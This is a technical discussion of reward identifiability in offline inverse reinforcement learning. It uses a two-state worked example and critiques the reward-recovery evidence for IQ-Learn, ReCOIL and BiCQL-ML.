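In the two-state example, the expert switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there, and γ = 0.5. Suppose IQ-Learn learns Q = 2 for the expert's action in each state and Q = 0 for the other action. Its policy then takes the expert's action 88% of the time. The soft value of both states is log(e² + 1) = 2.127, so the implicit reward is 2 − 0.5 × 2.127 = 0.94 for the expert's action and −1.06 for the other action.

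Adding 1 to both Q-values in state 1 leaves the policy unchanged, because the difference between them is still 2. But it raises V(1) to 3.127 and changes the implicit reward of every pair except (2, stay).

| Reward | (1, switch) | (1, stay) | (2, stay) | (2, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | −1.06 | 0.94 | −1.06 |
| Shifted | 1.94 | −0.56 | 0.94 | −1.56 |

The two rows differ by potential shaping, which adds c(s) − γE[c(s')] to the reward, where c is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. This adds 1 for switching out of state 1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for staying there, and subtracts 0.5 for returning to it from state 2. The learner's choices don't change because, after discounting, the deduction for moving into state 1 cancels the bonus for being there.

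Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of ambiguity when the environment is fixed and the expert maximises reward plus entropy. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

makes π optimal and v its soft value. To check this, add γE[v(s')] to both sides. The Q-function is then log π(a|s) + v(s), whose soft maximum over actions is v(s) and whose policy is π. No other rewards produce π. One can also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because its probabilities in each state add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values of the states.

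The formula complicates the claim that IQ-Learn recovers rewards and behavioural cloning (BC) doesn't. Setting v to zero leaves log π(a|s), so a cloned policy also provides a reward that explains it perfectly. The original reward in the table differs from this only by a constant because both states have the same value, which makes the reward log π(a|s) + 1.06. IQ-Learn can improve on BC's reward only if something in its training leads to a better v.

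According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and others showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the state and action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about a fixed environment to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon. The reward is again known only up to shaping, and also up to arbitrary changes at places the optimal policy reaches with probability zero.

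A deterministic expert reveals even less about the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a greedy policy shows which action has the highest expected value but not by how much. A constant reward explains such an expert, and so does a reward that gives the same positive value to all the expert's actions and zero to all others. Even for a stochastic expert, the formula above assumes an entropy weight of 1. If the true weight is λ, the first term becomes λ log π(a|s), so the scale of the reward can't be determined without knowing λ.

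Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity each data source leaves in the reward with the ambiguity each use can tolerate. Ambiguity from shaping is tolerable when training a policy in the same environment, but may not be when predicting behaviour in a different one.

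### Why a unique optimum doesn't settle the matter

Garg and colleagues prove that IQ-Learn's objective has a unique saddle point when the penalty on the reward is strongly convex. The penalty only selects one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, so the ambiguity about the expert's true reward remains.

In the two-state example, IQ-Learn's χ² penalty is proportional to the average squared reward on the expert's pairs, which is 0.88 for the original reward and 2.31 for the shifted one. Subtracting 1.873 from every Q-value of the original lowers the penalty to zero without changing the policy. The reward is then 0 on the expert's pairs and −2 on the others. Minimizing the penalty therefore gives zero reward wherever the expert goes, whether the expert enjoyed state 2, disliked state 1 or had a habit of switching.

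The strength of the penalty also affects the recovered reward. In the one-state example, where the expert chooses the first action 90% of the time, IQ-Learn's unique optimum has rewards of 0.13 and −1.16 when α = 0.5, and 0.21 and −1.89 when α = 10. For the expert's policy to maximise reward plus entropy, the two rewards would have to differ by log 9, or about 2.20. IQ-Learn's rewards approach this difference only as α grows.

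The reward also depends on the choice of divergence. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, Garg and colleagues' formulas give a reward of 0 everywhere for χ² and Jensen–Shannon, 1 for the forward KL and −1 for the standard form of the reverse KL. These constants make no difference when all episodes have the same length. But if a robot can end an episode by falling over, they create the survival and termination biases that LS-IQ was designed to remove.

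### What goes wrong when the dynamics change

Suppose that switching from state 2 now succeeds only half the time, and the learner otherwise stays in state 2. For the shifted reward to remain a shaped version of the original, the bonus of 1 in state 1 should now reduce the reward for (2, switch) by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the learner reaches state 1 only half the time. The reward for (2, switch) would have to be −1.06 − 0.25 = −1.31. But the stored reward is still −1.56, so the shifted and original rewards no longer have the same optimal policy.

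The table below adds a third reward, which depends only on the state and also fits the original policy exactly. In this environment it is unique up to a constant, since only a difference of 4 between V(2) and V(1) makes the rewards for both actions equal.

| Reward | State 1: switch, stay | State 2: stay, switch | Probability of staying in state 2 before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
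| Original | 0.94, −1.06 | 0.94, −1.06 | 88% | 88% |
| Shifted | 1.94, −0.56 | 0.94, −1.56 | 88% | 90% |
| State-only | −2.13, −2.13 | 1.87, 1.87 | 88% | 74% |

A natural interpretation of the state-only reward is that the expert likes being in state 2. After the dynamics change, it is less careful to avoid switching, because an attempt to switch is now less likely to move it out of that state. Under the original reward, the expert cares only about which button it presses, so the change doesn't affect its behavior. We can't tell from the recordings which of these two rewards the expert has.

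Larger shifts have larger effects. Subtracting 10 from both Q-values in state 1, instead of adding 1, still leaves the original policy the same, but after the change the learner in state 2 chooses to switch 58% of the time.

Keeping the next state in the reward avoids this inconsistency. Garg and colleagues recover a reward for each transition,

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s'),

and obtain r(s,a) by averaging over next states. In the shifted case, trying to switch from state 2 then earns −1.56 when it succeeds and −1.06 when it fails. The average under the new dynamics is −1.31, which is exactly what shaping requires. This is the case covered by the 1999 result.

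But this also means the transition reward can't predict how behaviour would change in a new environment. In any environment, the average of r(s,a,s') over next states plus γE[V(s')] equals Q(s,a). Q is therefore the soft Q-function for this reward under all dynamics, and the old policy is optimal everywhere. The IQ-Learn paper doesn't mention this, but it follows directly from the formula. Training a new policy on the transition reward in a new environment will, if it works, reproduce the policy IQ-Learn already had. Using r(s,a) instead can produce new behaviour, but that behaviour depends on the arbitrary values of the states.

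Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be moved to another environment. They suggest training a separate reward model on the Q-function as future work. Such a model would make the reward explicit but have the same ambiguity, since its training targets come from the same Q-function.

### What the recordings leave out

The example has so far assumed that we know Q for every action and where each action leads. An offline learner with only expert data lacks both. The expert's recordings in the two-state environment contain (1, switch) and (2, stay). Calculating the reward for (2, switch) requires the value of the next state, but the recordings don't include the transition from state 2 to state 1. Garg and colleagues note that one can sample the next state from the environment or from a model of it. Sampling from the environment would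 mean the method is no longer offline, and if the model were trained only on expert data, its prediction for (2, switch) would be a guess.

The data also don't determine the Q-values of unrecorded actions. In a tabular problem with a deterministic expert, IQ-Learn's offline loss keeps falling as these Q-values go to minus infinity, so the rewards recovered for those actions depend on when training stops. With a neural network, they also depend on how the network generalises.

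As shown earlier, IQ-Learn can make the implicit reward zero on every expert transition in the same tabular problem, whatever the policy. A plot of the reward along the expert's path would then be flat, even if the expert passed through both very good and very bad states.

Supplementary data can remove some of these problems by showing where other actions lead, which makes it possible to fit Q for those actions. The data don't reduce the ambiguity due to shaping, which remains even if the learner knows the dynamics perfectly.

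Continuous actions add an approximation because V is then computed from a separate policy network. That policy is optimal for the recovered reward only if its density is proportional to exp Q, which is often impossible for a Gaussian policy.

### The correlation experiments

The main evidence that IQ-Learn recovers meaningful rewards is a table of correlations with the true reward.

| Task | Correlation |
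|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

The 0.99 figure on Hopper comes from a run with ten expert demonstrations. Garg and colleagues compared each episode's total recovered reward with its total true reward, but they don't specify which policies produced the episodes. Hopper appears only among their online experiments, so the result almost certainly used rollouts and is not evidence about offline reward recovery.

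Correlating episode totals is also an easy test to pass. Hopper gives the robot a bonus for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls, so longer episodes tend to have higher returns. If three episodes of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps had true returns of 250, 1,500 and 3,500, a recovered reward of 1 for every step would give totals that have a correlation of 0.998 with those returns, even though it contains no information about how to hop. CartPole is an extreme case because its true reward is 1 for every step. A correlation over single steps would be undefined there, and a correlation over episodes can only measure whether the recovered total rises with the episode's length.

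Other methods' scores on Hopper also suggest this. GAIL had a correlation of 0.90 and SQIL 0.72. GAIL's reward would be constant if it matched the expert perfectly, so a correlation of 0.90 doesn't require a reward that explains the expert. IQ-Learn's 0.99 is higher, but the comparison doesn't show whether its reward is better or only tracks episode length more closely.

HalfCheetah offers stronger evidence because its episodes always last the same number of steps, so length can't explain its correlation of 0.86. But the recovered reward could still produce a high correlation by distinguishing good runs from bad ones without ranking the actions within a run. Pong, which has the lowest correlation, is the only one of the five tasks with images as input.

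Garg and colleagues also compared the rewards from IQ-Learn with those from a classical maximum-entropy method in a small grid world. The rewards were very similar, and IQ-Learn produced them more than three times as fast. This is evidence that IQ-Learn solves the same problem as the older method, but not that either found the expert's reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted, which amounts to giving every state the same value.

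The evidence that a version of IQ-Learn can learn state-only rewards is a picture of the reward it recovered in a maze where a point has to reach a target. The reward is high on all sides of the target, as it should be if it doesn't depend on the direction of movement.

### ReCOIL's offline correlations

Sikchi and colleagues tested reward recovery offline, which IQ-Learn's Hopper experiment did not. They trained ReCOIL on recordings of medium and expert quality and recovered the reward as Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')]. For each trajectory in the dataset, they added up the recovered rewards and compared the total with the true return. The correlation was 0.98 on Hopper and 0.92 on Walker2d.

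The theory behind ReCOIL suggests that its recovered reward does not correspond to the expert's intent, although the ReCOIL paper describes it that way. With the χ² divergence, the recovered reward at the optimum of the exact objective is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the ratio between the two mixtures that ReCOIL matches. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, ρ is 1 everywhere and the reward is zero. Without an entropy bonus, the final Q-function then retains nothing of the expert's preferences, as in an ideal run of ValueDICE.

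The practical algorithm uses a different loss, which leaves something to correlate. Setting its derivative to zero, with the values of the next states held fixed, gives

r(s,a) = 2m(d^E(s,a) − d^S(s)π(a|s)) / (m·d^E(s,a) + (1 − m)d^S(s,a)),

where d^S is the distribution of the supplementary data. The reward is 2 for expert pairs in states that the supplementary data never include, and it is never positive where the expert data are absent. It acts as a label for how typical a transition is of the expert data. The test trajectories came from a dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour, so a good label would give the expert trajectories high totals and the medium ones low totals. Their true returns differ in the same way, and on Hopper and Walker2d the differences in episode length would help too.

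Sikchi and colleagues caution that ReCOIL has the same ambiguity as other inverse reinforcement learning methods, that Pearson correlation isn't the right measure of a recovered reward, and that a metric such as EPIC might be better. EPIC, which Gleave and others proposed in 2020, removes shaping and differences of scale before comparing two rewards, so it would show whether the recovered and true rewards are equivalent. But removing the shaping requires rewards for a wide range of transitions, including many that an expert would never make, which are the ones offline methods have the least information about.

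### Retraining a policy on the recovered reward

A more demanding test is to discard the learned policy and train a new one from scratch on the recovered reward. If the reward is too high somewhere outside the recorded data, the new policy will probably learn to exploit the error. A correlation computed over existing trajectories would miss such errors.

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, carried out a test of this kind. BiCQL-ML learns an explicit reward network alongside a Q-function, and alternates between two steps:

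1. Hold the reward fixed and fit Q to it, with a conservative penalty equal to the average of log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) over the data.
2. Hold Q fixed and train the reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γ log Σ exp Q(s',b).

Both sums run over all actions b. Park derives the method from maximum likelihood, but observes that once Q is fixed, the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't depend on the reward. Its gradient with respect to the reward is therefore zero, and the second step replaces that gradient. The target of the second step, which Park calls a soft advantage, is IQ-Learn's implicit reward for a single transition.

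The conservative penalty is the BC loss. If the reward network always returned zero, the first step would therefore minimise IQ-Learn's offline loss, apart from the relative weights of its two terms. With a learned reward, BiCQL-ML instead pulls the implicit reward towards a target that is repeatedly refitted to that same implicit reward. If the reward network is flexible enough to fit its targets exactly, this term has no lasting effect on Q, and the method reduces to BC followed by reading back a reward. SPRINQL has a similar term, but takes its target from a ranking of the recordings.

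Park proves that the alternation converges to a unique reward, but only by assuming that the combined update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two rewards closer together. In a tabular problem without the conservative penalty, the first step finds the Q-function for a reward and the second turns it back into the same reward, so every reward is a fixed point and the assumption fails. The proof also defines the second step as maximising the likelihood, which Park has just shown does not depend on the reward. Another theorem concludes that the expert is optimal under the learned reward, but it assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward's parameters.

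The experiments used one or ten expert trajectories on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. After learning the reward offline, Park held it fixed and used it to train a policy with SAC in the simulator. With one trajectory, the policy outperformed BC, DAC and ValueDICE on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten, it matched or outperformed the other methods on all four tasks. Park presents the results as learning curves, without a table of returns.

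These scores show that the learned reward can guide a new policy in the original environment, including in states the expert never visited. BiCQL-ML's final policy needed rollouts and BC's didn't, so the scores don't show that BiCQL-ML is a better offline imitator than BC. BC also failed on every robot when trained on one trajectory, unlike Li and Xu's regularised version of BC.

Two simple comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. One is a constant positive reward, which would encourage Hopper, Walker2d and Ant to stay upright because their episodes end when they fall. The other is log π(a|s) from a well-regularised cloned policy, which is as consistent with the demonstrations as the learned reward. If SAC did as well with this second reward as with BiCQL-ML's, the reward network would be adding little. Park trained and tested in the same environment, so shaping could not have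 affected the optimal policy, and the experiment therefore tests how well the reward generalises to new states, not whether it is the expert's reward.

### Observations that would narrow the ambiguity

Watching the same expert under different dynamics gives the missing information about states. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they are value-distinguishing. This means that shaping with a function w in one environment can change the reward in exactly the same way as shaping with a function w̃ in the other only if w or w̃ is constant.

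The two versions of the two-state environment meet the condition. Staying has the same effect in both, so w and w̃ must be equal. Switching from state 2 then requires 0.5w(1) = 0.25w(1) + 0.25w(2), so w(1) = w(2). An observer who watched the expert after the change could therefore distinguish the three rewards in the earlier table. When in state 2, an expert with the state-only reward would stay 74% of the time, and one with the original reward would stay 88% of the time.

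This assumes that the expert has the same reward in both environments and has fully adapted to the new one. The method may also need a lot of data. About 30 visits to state 2 would give reasonable evidence for 74% over 88%, but separating 88% from 90% would take around 700 visits. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the method is reliable only if small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the values.

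A second environment does not always resolve the ambiguity in the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous whenever non-trivial shaping in each environment can produce the same altered reward. In the extreme case where actions never affect the next state, the expert cannot pursue the states it prefers, so changing the transitions between states reveals nothing about those preferences.

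A different discount factor can substitute for different dynamics because it changes how much the expert cares about future states. A deadline has a similar effect within one environment. If there is no reward for where the expert ends up, its choice at the last step depends only on the immediate reward. In state 2, it would then stay 88% of the time under the original reward, 92% under the shifted one and 50% under the state-only one. Cao and colleagues show that the expert's behavior determines the running reward up to a constant if that reward doesn't change over time, the final reward is known and the environment allows sufficiently varied paths. Two steps are enough in the two-state example. In its usual form, IQ-Learn can't use changes in behavior near a deadline because it fits one policy for all time steps. The usual MuJoCo experts may not show such changes either, since they typically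 act as though the episode had no time limit.

An assumption about the reward can make up for missing observations. If the reward depends only on the state, the two-state example has a single solution, up to a constant. With more actions, there are many policies that no state-only reward fits. In those cases, the data can at least show that the assumption is wrong.

A person can also provide some information about the shaping function c by judging which of two short recordings is better, if the recordings start in the same state and end in different ones. This works because shaping changes the discounted total reward over T steps by c(s₀) − γ^T E[c(s_T)]. SPRINQL's ranking of whole datasets is a much coarser version of this comparison, and it depends on someone having sorted the recordings correctly.

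The AdaptDICE experiments already include demonstrations from two robots with different bodies, which is close to the kind of data that Cao and colleagues' theorem requires. A direct test of reward recovery could use such pairs to recover a reward from one or several robots, train a policy on it for a held-out robot, and compare that policy with an expert trained on the true reward for the same robot. Including log π(a|s) as a baseline would show whether the recovered reward had captured anything beyond which actions the expert tends to take.
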